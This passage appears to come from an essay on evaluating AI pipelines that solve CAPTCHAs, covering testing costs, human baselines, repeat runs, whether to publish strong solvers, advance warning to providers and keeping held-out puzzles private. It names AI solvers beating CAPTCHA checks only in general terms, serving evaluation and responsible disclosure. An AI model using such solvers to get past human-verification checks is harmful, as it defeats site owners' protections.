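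Hidden signals probably caused much of the fall from 76% to 30%, so the fall is not evidence that the puzzles became harder. No row in the table supports the headline that AI solves 76% of CAPTCHAs.

### What full testing costs

One objection is that few teams can afford all this, but the model calls are not the main problem. At the invented prices, filling in the sample table once would cost about $280, and doing it three times with each of two backbones would cost about $1,700. By comparison, ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost $17,000 to $50,000 each, even though ARC Prize's testing policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run.

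Human testing is affordable too, because CAPTCHAs are short. If three people attempt each of the 600 puzzles and take half a minute each time, the testing takes 15 hours in total. ARC Prize paid its participants $115 for a 90-minute session in which they attempted about nine games.

Labour is a more serious expense, because somebody has to design the held-out families, build the controls and read the logs. The International Network says it is still an open question what evaluators should put first when they can't do everything. For CAPTCHAs, they can reasonably choose based on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. A website's owner can skip the ablations and the comparison of models, and run only the attack on the whole check and the test with people. A team that claims its pipeline is clever can skip the attack on the whole check but not the repeated loop.

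When money is short, it is usually better to cut repeat runs than puzzles. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, but the Princeton researchers warn that a single run can score well above or below an agent's true performance. A team could compromise by running every puzzle once and repeating a random fifth of them to check the solver's consistency.

### Whether to publish a strong pipeline

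The other objection is that a full report may help attackers. For this reason, it would be risky to copy ARC Prize's rule that a custom system can earn a verified score only if its developers publish everything needed to run it. ARC Prize lists entries that it mostly does not verify on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, separate from its own tests of models. This separation is a good idea for CAPTCHAs too. The leaderboard requires systems to be general-purpose and reproducible, but a list of CAPTCHA attacks should include specialised ones, since an attacker doesn't need a general system, and it shouldn't require developers to release working code.

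Secrecy has a price, however. Other teams could not have rerun Halligan if its developers had withheld the code.

The disclosure list avoids much of this conflict. Scores, costs, hours and a general description of each component are enough for most readers to judge a result, and they help an attacker far less than a working program would. The developers could also let an independent tester run the code privately. NIST has started a broadly similar programme that tests AI models on data they have not seen. It will begin with models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Nothing suggests that the programme will cover CAPTCHA pipelines, but a similar arrangement could.

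Warning the affected company before publication also reduces the harm. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their results four weeks ahead, because agents might soon submit apps in large numbers. With the same notice, a CAPTCHA provider could change a puzzle or adjust its hidden checks.

Held-out puzzles should stay private even when the developers publish everything else, because they lose their value once designers can tune a system on them. Even sending them to a company's model creates some risk of a leak. ARC Prize forbids the companies whose models it tests to keep its private tasks, but still expects some to leak over time and replaces the benchmark roughly once a year.
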